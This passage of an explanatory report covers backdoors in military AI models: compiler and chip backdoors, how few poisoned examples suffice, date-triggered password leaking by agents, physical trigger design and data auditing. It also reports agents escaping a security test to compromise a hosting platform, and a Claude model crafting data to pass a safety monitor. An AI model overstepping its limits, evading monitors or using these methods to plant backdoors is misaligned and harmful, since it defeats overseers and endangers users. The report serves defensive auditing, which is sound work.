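Clifford and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this translation. The compiler inserts a small calculation that checks the input for a particular sequence of bits and changes the output when it finds one. In their example, the compiled model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat, but labels the same cat a lion once the researchers add a trigger that people can't see. The backdoor doesn't depend on the weights, so the same compiler would add it again if the model were retrained and recompiled.

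The researchers describe three ways such a backdoor could reach a user. A supplier could deliver a model it has already compiled. A user could download a compiler as a finished program that doesn't match its published source code. Or someone could add malicious code to the compiler's source code, which many outside programmers may help write.

To compare ImpNet with other attacks, Clifford and colleagues divide the path from raw data to output into 24 parts and mark where each attack enters and where an inspector could find it. BadNets enters with the data. Other backdoors enter through the architecture, the weights, the compiled code or the operating system. Inspectors can reliably detect some of them, including ImpNet, only at the stage where the attacker inserted them. An audit of the drone contractor's dataset and trained weights would miss a backdoor that the compiler adds later. In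 the machine code the buyer receives, the backdoor's extra calculation is very hard to distinguish from the rest.

ImpNet would be less practical against a drone camera than against text or stored image files. Its trigger is an exact pattern of bits, and Clifford and colleagues found that adding random noise to the input removes it, though this also lowers accuracy. A camera adds its own noise, and the light and viewing angle change during flight. The researchers expect that a trigger with built-in error correction would survive added noise, but on a drone it would also have to survive changes in light and angle.

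Ross Anderson, one of ImpNet's creators, says that to trust a model, users need to establish the origin of the model, the compiler, the training data and the order of that data, or "in short, everything" (quoted in Schneier, 2022, *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*).

If the drone buyer runs the 3,000 images on an office computer, the acceptance test covers a model compiled differently from the one on the drone. Testing on the drone's own computer fixes that mismatch.

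### Hardware and system software

A chip can add a backdoor to a model whose files are all clean. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evil from Within* on a commercial design for an accelerator, a chip that speeds up a neural network's calculations. They added a circuit that monitors the weights as they stream into the chip and replaces 30 of them. The model running on the chip then classified stop signs as right-of-way signs when a trigger covered a sixteenth of the image.

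The stored model never changes, so its file will pass an authenticity check. The extra circuit made the accelerator only 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. Engineers usually look for tampering by comparing a chip with a clean one, but if the designer or a component vendor did the tampering, no clean one exists. They would then have to reverse-engineer the chip's circuits, which is difficult with billions of transistors.

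The attack requires access at two times, and different people can carry out each stage. First, someone has to add the circuit before or during manufacture. This could be the chip's designer, a company that supplies part of the design, the factory, or someone who intercepts the design files. At this point the attacker doesn't know which model the chip will run. Later, someone has to obtain the model from a device in use, calculate the replacement weights and load them onto the chip, for example through a software update or during a workshop visit.

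Until someone loads those weights, the chip works normally, even on images with the trigger. A buyer who guessed which roof panel was the trigger and tested it would see correct answers and accept the drone, which could then get the backdoor at its first repair.

Warnecke and colleagues think large companies and states could carry out such an attack, and mention military and aerospace systems as likely targets. But the 30 weights they replaced were 0.069% of their traffic-sign network, so it had only about 43,000 weights, while a modern vision model may have hundreds of millions. The chip has little memory for replacement weights, so the attack would be harder if a larger model needed many more. Lazarus suggests that some large models may need changes to only a few neurons, but nobody appears to have combined the two methods.

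An attacker may be able to change a model while it runs without using a special chip. The security firm Eclypsium reported in October 2026 that intruders could do this by tampering with the computer the model runs on. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, writes that the easiest target is the host computer, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Firmware, the built-in software that controls components, is another way in. In Eclypsium's example, an intruder steers a coding model towards insecure code. On a drone, the people who maintain the onboard computer would have this kind of access. A change in the computer's working memory wouldn't show up in the stored copy of the model.

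### Updates after acceptance

The contractor will release new versions of the drone model as vehicles, cameras and terrain change. Each new version goes through training and compilation again, often with new data and sometimes with different staff. The 96% that the buyer measured applies to the old version. Even if the buyer repeats the test and gets 97%, the update may have introduced a backdoor.

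Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared starting point before deployment and after each update. For the drone, the comparison would have to cover more than the weights, since a new camera driver or firmware version can change what the model receives or how it runs.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

Almost all the attacks described so far, including the work Microsoft publicised in November 2026, are demonstrations by researchers on models or chips they controlled. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three of them also worked on Kerkoporta. Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

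Coding agents matter to the drone buyer, even though drones don't run them, because the contractor's engineers may use them. A backdoored agent would act with the engineers' permissions, which may include access to the training data and weights.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's detectors had also found no coordinated attacks among models in public repositories. That result is only weak evidence that those models were clean, because the detectors could miss a backdoor and worked less well on some kinds of model than on others.

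Attackers have, however, broken into many of the places where they could plant one:

- **Model files.** Attackers have uploaded files to public platforms that look like models but run malicious code when a user opens them. Scanners and safer file formats now catch much of this, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they don't examine how a model behaves once it is running.
- **Insiders.** According to a Chinese news report that Reuters cited, an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sabotaged the training of a model by changing code. Most of the other insider cases that Reese and colleagues list involve theft, such as former Tesla engineers accused of taking Autopilot code to a new employer.
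- **Code repositories.** In June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's code repositories after a self-spreading program called Miasma reached them through AI coding tools, according to the software company Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026).
- **Hosting platforms.** In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents got out of a security test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many public models. Zeng and colleagues cite the case as an example of a serious security incident involving agents. Earlier, researchers at the security firm Wiz had found weaknesses there that gave them access to other customers' private models.
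- **AI servers.** Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe intruders who broke into exposed AI systems to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. In the same month, Tucker (2026), in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, reported on attacks against freely available AI software.
- **Developers' tools.** Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake add-on for programmers. Its "backdoor" is a hidden way into the programmer's computer, not behaviour hidden in a model.

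None of these incidents is known to have put a trigger into a model. The intruders mostly wanted money, passwords or trade secrets. But someone who steals an engineer's password to mine cryptocurrency may also be able to change a dataset or a weights file, and could sell that access to a government that wants to plant a trigger.

No backdoored military model appears to be publicly known. How much this should reassure a buyer depends on whether such a case would become public. Banerjee, who writes about AI sabotage for the compute policy team at the research institute IAPS, argues that nobody hears about the most successful operations, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them. A military could also fail to notice a backdoor in its own model, even after the enemy has used it.

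## How little poisoned data is enough

Someone who gets into the drone contractor's dataset still has to change enough of it for the model to learn the trigger. In published experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed ranges from 23 to several hundred thousand, depending on the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of training.

### Why a model learns from so few examples

Suppose the contractor trains on 100,000 images, and 250 of them are labeled "civilian" but show army trucks with a roof panel. The usual loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label in the dataset. A model that has already learned to tell vehicles apart might give the correct label a probability of 99% on a typical clean image, a loss of 0.01. It might give "civilian" only 1% for an army truck with a panel, a loss of 4.6. The poisoned images would then make up 0.25%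 of the dataset but account for more than half of the total loss.

The model could reduce its loss on the poisoned images by classifying every army truck as civilian, but that would raise its loss on thousands of clean images of army trucks. Responding to the panel does not raise the loss on clean images, because none of them contains a panel. Training therefore tends to produce weights that use the panel, and accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

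The clean images push the model towards a narrow false rule but do little to remove it. An image without a panel contains no evidence about what a panel means, so a million more such images wouldn't directly contradict the rule. This suggests the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. The argument is only approximate, because all the images adjust the same weights, and further clean training can weaken a backdoor.

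*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyzes a single artificial neuron mathematically. If the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 10,000, a model that learns its own features, as neural networks do, needs a trigger only 10 times stronger, with no loss of accuracy on clean data. A model with fixed features needs one 100 times stronger. A vision model is far more complex than one neuron, so these figures may not carry over.

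### 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger language models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

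Models of each size trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words in a text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. Those documents made up 0.0035%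 of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack worked about equally well with a poisoned share of 0.1% or 5%, once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate.

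In both experiments, the models behaved normally without the trigger, even when the input contained a similar phrase. A buyer testing guessed phrases could therefore have come close to the trigger and seen nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, by contrast, responded to a real Post-it that only resembled its trigger.

Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't check whether the behaviour survived the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Anthropic, whose staff worked on the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get any text into a training dataset than to write enough of it.

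*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a finished training dataset. To get 250 poisoned documents in, an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they could do with automated commenting. An annotator at the drone contractor would have an easier task, because they could mislabel 250 trucks directly.

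### More harmful behaviour

Results from 2026 on the question that Souly and colleagues left open are mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. In about 92% of tests, the resulting agents ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

The trigger for that result was a kind of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of tests with the same share of poison. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of tests in a single training run. So 250 documents would probably be too few to produce this behaviour in a model of this size. But the success rate with the file path rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% and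 then 93% in the largest, which had only 4 billion weights, so a much larger model might need less poison.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to upload a user's passwords and keys once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half the data. With about 1,000 or more, most runs did. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs on the same mixture ended with almost equal training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a contractor could not have used the loss to tell which runs had produced a reliable backdoor.

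When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also misbehaved without the trigger, which exposed the backdoor. Clean data therefore helps the attacker, because it trains the model to act normally when the trigger is absent.

Some fine-tuning attacks need far less poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained to adapt a language model. In that study, 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the data, gave the attack a success rate above 90% and left accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged.

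### Poisoned records of an agent's work

Developers often train agents on traces, step-by-step records of another agent carrying out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three points where an attacker could compromise this process. In each case the attacker wanted the finished agent to send a user's private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared.

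The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to supply poisoned traces. The researchers fine-tuned agents on about 4,000 customer-service traces. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned traces and worked 1% of the time with 80. With 100, or 2.5% of the data, it worked 97% of the time. For agents that browse websites, it worked 99% of the time with 454 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

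An attacker could instead publish a pretrained model that already has the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained such models on a large amount of poisoned data, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer would. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and every time on web tasks.

The third point of attack is where the developer collects the traces. If the recording agent visits a web page or uses a tool that the attacker controls, hidden text there can make it leak data, and the developer then trains a new agent on the recorded traces. The attack always worked when 5% of customer-service traces were poisoned, and it worked 92% of the time when 2.3% of web traces were. Hidden text alone made agents without this training leak data only 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web, so the poisoned traces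 account for the rest.

The developer would not have noticed the backdoor from performance figures. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean traces, and more than the models they started from. In customer service, fine-tuning on traces from the compromised tool raised the completion rate from 23% to 44%. In another test, further training that rewarded a backdoored agent for completing tasks raised its completion rate by about ten percentage points, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The agent could leak the data and still complete the task, so the reward did not discourage the leak.

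| Experiment | Stage of training | Too few poisoned examples | Enough | Share of the data when enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning | Not listed | 23 | 4.2% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Fine-tuning | 40 | 100 | 2.5% |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | First stage | 100 | 250 | 0.0035% or less at standard dataset sizes |
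| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Fine-tuning | Below 225 | 454 | 1% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Below 750 | About 1,000 | Varied |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, file-path trigger | First stage | Not listed | About 500,000 | 0.1% |

All of these are language models. The closest image-based case to the drone is *CIS-BA* (2025), which tested a network that finds objects in video. Its trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack success rate levelled off once poisoned images exceeded 0.9% of the training data, and normal detection stayed stable. *RPP* (2026) reports over 95% success with 0.3% of the data poisoned when some classes are much rarer than others, as military vehicles are in drone footage. In a dataset of 100,000 images, those shares would be 900 and 300 images. Both results are percentages, so they don't show whether a larger dataset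 would require more poisoned images.

### Poison with correct labels

Relabelling would expose the 250 army trucks marked "civilian", but it wouldn't help if the attacker had used only true labels, for example by adding roof panels to pictures of delivery vans.

Poisoned images work less well with true labels than with false ones, because true labels usually produce a smaller loss. A model that already recognises a van by its shape gives "civilian" a high probability, so the image teaches it little about the panel. Attackers therefore alter images so that the model relies more on the trigger. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how this exploits the fact that a model may learn a faint pattern that annotators can't see when they label what the picture shows. *HalluProbe* (2026) notes that backdoors made with correct labels are generally weaker but harder to notice, and that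 cleaning methods that look for wrong labels are less effective against them.

Telling inspectors what to expect may not help. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), researchers briefed 20 people on typical triggers and showed them groups of five images, one of them poisoned. The participants did no better than guessing. A trigger that a drone must see from the air can't be as faint as the ones in that study, so an inspector could see a panel on a van's roof. But if the van is correctly labeled "civilian", the inspector would have no error to report.

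### Automatic screening

Software can check every item in a dataset, which people usually can't. One common method flags an example if its label differs from those of the most similar examples. This method suits poison such as mislabelled trucks, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that correctly labelled poison can evade such checks. It recommends also using robust training and inspecting the finished model.

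Other methods compare the data with a small set of examples that the developer trusts. *SAGE* (2026) reports that five such methods failed in earlier tests even when slightly under 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was bad. Filters also tend to throw out a lot of clean data, which a contractor short of drone footage can't easily spare.

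Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned traces through four AI models built to detect unsafe content. When the attacker had supplied the traces directly, none of the four caught more than 8%. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service traces, because they contained addresses and card numbers. One screening model caught 69% of the poisoned web traces from the compromised environment, with no false alarms. It still missed 372 of 1,242, and the web backdoor began to have an effect at 225. These are general safety filters, so a tool designed to find poisoned traces might do better.

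An attacker who can test data against the filter has a further advantage. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to write training data that would pass a safety monitor but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, which resembled one that Anthropic uses on real training data, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

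Misalignment here means that the model behaves badly in general, without a trigger. Ordinary tests are more likely to reveal this than to reveal a backdoor, because the bad behaviour isn't limited to one rare input. The experiment shows that training data can pass a monitor and still make a model behave worse, but it isn't evidence about hidden triggers. The setup deliberately favoured the attacker, and Anthropic describes the monitor as only one of its defences. A supplier who knows which screening product a military buyer uses could practise against it in the same way.

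### Auditing a random sample of the data

A buyer with access to the training data could have people inspect part of it. Suppose a dataset of 10 million items contains 250 poisoned ones, and an auditor checks 10,000 at random. By the same formula as for test images, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned item is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned item, the auditor would have to check about 120,000 items. At ten seconds each, that would take about 330 hours, which is feasible for a large programme.

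The auditor also has to recognise a poisoned item when it comes up. If the auditor recognises half of the poisoned items they see, the chance of finding one among 10,000 sampled items falls from 22% to 12%, and if they recognise a tenth, it falls to 2.5%. For correctly labelled images with invisible triggers, the chance is close to zero however many the auditor checks.

Sampling is less likely to find poisoned items in a larger dataset. If the dataset grows tenfold to 100 million items and 250 poisoned ones are still enough, a sample of 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance of containing one. The auditor would have to check ten times as many items to have the same chance of finding one as before.

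A random sample is much more likely to include poisoned data when the dataset is small. In the customer-service experiment, where 100 of about 4,000 traces were poisoned, checking 120 at random would give about a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned trace. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with fine-tuning data, and could check all 2,000 recent images that the drone contractor uses to adapt its model to a new region.

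An auditor can also choose images by risk instead of at random, starting with those from a new supplier or those that a second model labels differently. After finding one suspicious truck, the auditor can look for others by searching the whole dataset for the same panel. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. But the drone buyer's contract doesn't include the training images, so the buyer can inspect only the model.

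## Triggers that military sensors and systems can pick up

An attacker has to choose the trigger before training begins, perhaps years before using it. The trigger should be too rare to turn up in the buyer's tests. The attacker must also be able to produce it at the chosen moment, and the drone's camera has to record it clearly enough for the model to respond.

A trigger should be easy to place in the field but rare in ordinary footage, and these demands conflict. A single bright pixel in a dark corner of the image, like the one in BadNets, never appears by accident, but nobody on the ground can put one into a drone's video. A green tarpaulin is easy to throw over a truck, but ordinary army trucks carry them too, so the backdoor would activate in tests and in daily use. The coloured roof panel falls between these two on both counts.

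IARPA notes that a trigger can also be something ordinary, as long as it is present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the AI. Its example is a classifier that labels anyone with a military patch a civilian. If any patch set it off, this would be a poor trigger, because many soldiers in the test images would wear one and the model would mislabel them. A single specific patch would work better, such as the badge of a unit that the test images don't show.

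| Kind of trigger | Rarity in ordinary inputs | Reliability | What a person would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added patch, such as a roof panel | As rare as the attacker likes | High in edited images, lower through a camera | An odd marking |
| Ordinary object, such as an umbrella | Depends on the object and the place | Varies widely between experiments | Usually nothing |
| Image-wide style, such as a sepia tint | Rare, unless light or dust imitates it | High in edited images | A picture that looks wrong all over |
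| Phrase | Random words are rare, common sayings are not | Depends on the phrase and the training | Random words stand out |
| Date or place | Absent from tests run earlier or elsewhere | High only if the system receives the date or position | Nothing |

### The SaTML triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, that lets us compare three of these kinds of trigger in a single model. Contestants received an image classifier that sorted photographs into 1,000 everyday classes and contained 16 backdoors. They built tools to help people work out the triggers.

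In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) describe how they planted the backdoors. For a patch trigger, they pasted a small picture at a random place in the image, covering about 8% of its area. For a style trigger, they used software to redraw the whole image in a texture such as jaguar fur. For an object trigger, they relabelled photographs that already contained the object, without changing any pixels. Together, all 16 backdoors reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

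| Kind | Triggers | Training images poisoned per trigger | Attack success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% | 95% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82% to 100% | 94% |
| Object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut, spoon, carrot, chair, potted plant | About 1 in 1,500 | 18% to 43% | 33% |

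The objects did much worse than the patches, even with twice as many poisoned images. One likely reason is that a pasted patch is always whole and fairly large, while a fork in a photograph may be tiny or half hidden. Other experiments have had far more success with ordinary objects, so 33% isn't an upper limit. Casper and colleagues think object triggers may be the most realistic of the three kinds. Unlike the objects, the patches and styles never had to be captured by a camera.

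Style triggers worked about as well as patches, and the contestants' tools were less helpful to people trying to identify them. But an attacker can't give a real battlefield the texture of jaguar fur. Reese and colleagues used simpler image-wide triggers, such as a sepia filter. An attacker with access to the drone's camera software could apply one to every frame. Without that access, the attacker would have to wait for dust or a low sun, which also tint images when there is no attack.

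### What low reliability costs the attacker

Suppose five army trucks have to get past the drone, and the attack fails if the model labels even one of them military. If the trigger works 95% of the time, independently for each truck, all five get through 77% of the time. If it works only 33% of the time, all five get through 0.4% of the time.

Video makes it even harder for a trigger to hide a truck, because the model may label the same truck in hundreds of frames, and a single "military" label could be enough to make an operator look. Neighbouring frames are too alike to count as independent tries, but a trigger that works a third of the time is still unlikely to hide a truck for a whole flight.

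A failed trigger can also reveal the backdoor. When the trigger fails and the model correctly labels a truck military, the operators have a picture of an army truck with a strange panel on its roof. If the model labels the next such truck civilian, an analyst can compare the two pictures. For the same reason, the attacker can't safely test the trigger in front of the real drone and needs a copy of the model to test it on.

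A trigger's low reliability matters much less when the attacker needs only one success. TrojAI's evaluators also planted backdoors in models that screen PDF files for malware. If an intruder sends such a model ten infected files, each with an independent one-in-three chance of getting past it, at least one gets through 98% of the time.

### From pasted images to real cameras

A trigger on a real object changes in size, angle and colour as the camera moves. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks trained with a trigger of fixed appearance and position became far less effective when either changed.

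In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how a trigger's size and position affect a backdoored object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. They trained the detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide in the top left corner. The trigger worked 87% of the time at that size, but less than 10% of the time when they shrank it to 10 pixels, as if it were farther away. In another test, a trigger that worked 85% of the time in its training position worked about 4% of the time on average across the image.

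To fix this, Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug from many angles and pasted it into training images at random sizes and positions, which made the trigger work over much more of the image. But they pasted the mug into the test images too, so the result doesn't show how well a mug on a real table would work as a trigger. They also poisoned 30% of the training images to make the detector mislabel objects, and 70% to make it miss them. An annotator couldn't hide that much poison from colleagues, so the attack suits a malicious supplier who runs the whole training process.

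*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) compared pasted triggers with real ones. Four detectors were trained on traffic signs with a blue square pasted onto the images by computer, then tested on photographs of real signs carrying real squares. The detectors missed the signs 93% to 98% of the time with pasted squares in fixed positions, and 60% to 85% of the time with real squares. Backdoors that changed a sign's label succeeded 92% to 98% of the time with pasted squares and 68% to 90% with real ones.

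Even those figures overstate the attack's success, because a detector can draw two boxes around one object, and experimenters usually count a success if either box has the attacker's label. On the real photographs, the detectors also reported the true sign in 19% to 44% of cases. An older attack made one detector give the false label 94% of the time, but that detector still reported the true sign 99% of the time. In a military system, a drone operator would see the same truck marked both "civilian" and "military", which is more likely to prompt an investigation than to hide the truck.

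Dunnett and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the training program, and they found data poisoning alone unreliable for making objects disappear. The umbrella experiment in *CIS-BA* was more successful, although it altered only the labels. A person under a raised umbrella is a much larger feature than a small blue square. The researchers filmed nine videos with a phone, 17,100 frames in all. In six of them they varied the light, the viewing angle and the distance, from 1 to 17 metres, and two detectors mislabelled or missed the person about 99% of the time. In the other three they varied the pose, the person and the umbrella, and the average was between 95% and 98%.

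To be this reliable, the trigger had to be fairly common. Because the attacker changed only labels, the training set already had to contain many images of people under umbrellas, and about 1.5% of its images did. A random test of 3,000 similar images would include about 45 of them. The backdoor also went off when the umbrella was in the wrong position, in 0.5% to 3.9% of such frames on average and 11% in the worst video. An attacker who wants an equally reliable but rarer trigger has to add images to the dataset, which takes more access than changing labels.

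Clothing can also be a trigger. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used a T-shirt bought online, and the backdoor hid whoever wore it from detection. Over 19 videos and more than 11,800 frames, the success rate reached 100% in most conditions, including crowds. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained model that already contained the backdoor, one detector still missed the wearer 78% of the time on average. A uniform or a vest could be the trigger on a battlefield.

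The object also has to be in the right place. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition, and earrings worked much worse than the other six. The attack's success rate fell as the researchers moved an earring away from the face. If the drone model behaves similarly, a panel on the truck's roof should work better than a flag on the ground beside it.

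A panel or a T-shirt also stays in place until someone removes it. *FIGhost* (2025) points out that such triggers affect every target that carries them and that removing them by hand can expose the attacker, so it proposes fluorescent ink instead. *LaserGuider* (2024) uses spots of laser light, which an attacker can switch on and off from a distance, and reports a success rate of over 90%. Both attacks are on traffic-sign recognition. Keeping a laser spot on a moving truck, in daylight and in view of a drone, would be harder.

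### Satellite, thermal and radar images

A trigger may be only a few pixels wide in an image taken from above. A panel one metre wide is 10 pixels across if each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, and about three if each covers 30 centimetres, as in the sharpest commercial satellite images. Dunnett and colleagues left out any trigger smaller than four pixels. A panel that fools a model using images from a low-flying drone could therefore be too small to affect one using satellite images.

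*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers put backdoors into classifiers of satellite and aerial images, using triggers they added digitally to the image files. One method blends a second picture into the image so faintly that people can't see it. No arrangement of objects on the ground could reproduce such a pattern. The attacker would need access to the files between the satellite and the model, and someone with that access might prefer to edit targets such as trucks out of the images.

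Thermal cameras record heat instead of colour, so an orange panel at the same temperature as the roof might hardly show. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists "temperature modulation" as a way to trigger a backdoor in an object detector. A heated or cooled panel could show clearly on a thermal camera even if soldiers nearby couldn't see it.

Radar images could also contain triggers. Synthetic-aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. Its images are hard for people to interpret, which is one reason to have a model do it. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attacker placing corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar signal strongly back to its source, on and near a tank to mislead a target-recognition model. A reflector's brightness depends on the viewing angle, so the method looks for arrangements that work from many angles.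 The model had no backdoor, so this is an adversarial example, but it shows that an attacker could use cheap metal objects to put a chosen pattern into a radar image. A backdoored model could have learned that pattern in advance.

### Agents that move

Some military models steer vehicles. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the rewards so that the program receives a reward for the wrong action when the trigger is present.

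Reese and colleagues did this in a simple simulated world where an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. In one version, the trigger was a change to the numbers that the agent received from its sensors. An enemy in the field probably could not make such a change, so in another version the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. Lava was placed at random, so a cross could occur by chance but rarely did. When the backdoored agent saw a cross, it headed into the lava.

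They also trained a simulated wheeled robot that senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Other objects normally moved around the robot at random. When they moved in a set formation, such as flanking or following the robot, it drove at an obstacle it should have avoided. Bystanders could reproduce this trigger without carrying or painting anything, and an observer would see only people walking. The trigger has been shown to work only in simulation, where no rain or dust interferes with the lidar.

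A trigger can cause a failure after it has gone out of view. In another of these worlds, a pattern of grey wall squares made the agent take a wrong turn once it could no longer see the pattern. An investigator who looked only at the last few seconds before the mistake would miss the cause.

### Phrases, dates and places

An intelligence agency might use a language model to summarise intercepted messages and public posts. An enemy can write some of those texts and include a trigger phrase. Light and distance don't affect a copied phrase as they do a visual trigger, although translation could change it.

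Reese and colleagues found a trade-off between rarity and concealment. Random words seldom set off a backdoor by accident, but readers are more likely to notice them. A common saying attracts no attention, but innocent users can set off the backdoor by writing it. Some early triggers were also exposed by the model's own output. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words whenever someone entered "mercury", because the three words appeared together so often in its training data.

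The triggered behaviour can be harder to notice than the trigger phrase. The trigger made later models answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. They wrote new advertisements to suit the question instead of repeating those from their training. A backdoor of this kind in an analyst's model might add a false conclusion to an otherwise accurate summary.

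If the trigger is a date, the attacker doesn't have to send anything to the system. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to leak passwords leaked them once the system clock reached a chosen year. Tests run before the trigger date won't reveal such a backdoor unless the testers move the clock forward. However, the attacker can't bring the date forward if war starts earlier than expected, and every copy of the model starts to misbehave at once, which is hard to overlook.

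A date or place can act as a trigger only if the system receives it as input. The drone classifier receives only pixels, not the date or its location. If its software also supplied coordinates, an attacker could make it fail only over one valley. Otherwise the attacker would have to use something visible from the air, such as a particular bridge, and hope that the fighting took place near it.

### Natural trojans

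A model can also have a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan, or a "natural vulnerability" when they want to avoid suggesting intent. It comes from a shortcut in the training data, a feature that usually accompanies a label but isn't the reason for it. Training tends to keep the model's reliance on the shortcut because it lowers the loss.

One example is a model that sorts aerial images by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to treat a soccer field as strong evidence of a school. It may then mislabel a base that has a soccer field as a school. An adversary who knew this could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. A random test sample would include few such bases, if any.

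Reese and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this in a model they had fine-tuned on a public collection of over a million satellite images. The model identified about 60 types of facility with 67% accuracy. For each type of facility, they checked whether the model's errors varied with the hour, month, cloud cover and map zone. For military facilities, the model made fewer errors in the map zones between 30 and 60 degrees east, which include much of the Middle East, than elsewhere. Its error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock also differed from its error rate during the rest of the day.

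Both differences were more than 14 standard errors from zero, too large to attribute to chance even though the team had searched many bands and hours for the biggest effect. But both may have the same cause. Many imaging satellites pass over each place at about the same local time, so if the hours are in universal time, they partly indicate longitude. The method assumes that hour and place are independent, and the team calls the analysis exploratory. An adversary could use such a result to decide where to build a base, though it couldn't move an existing one to another map zone.

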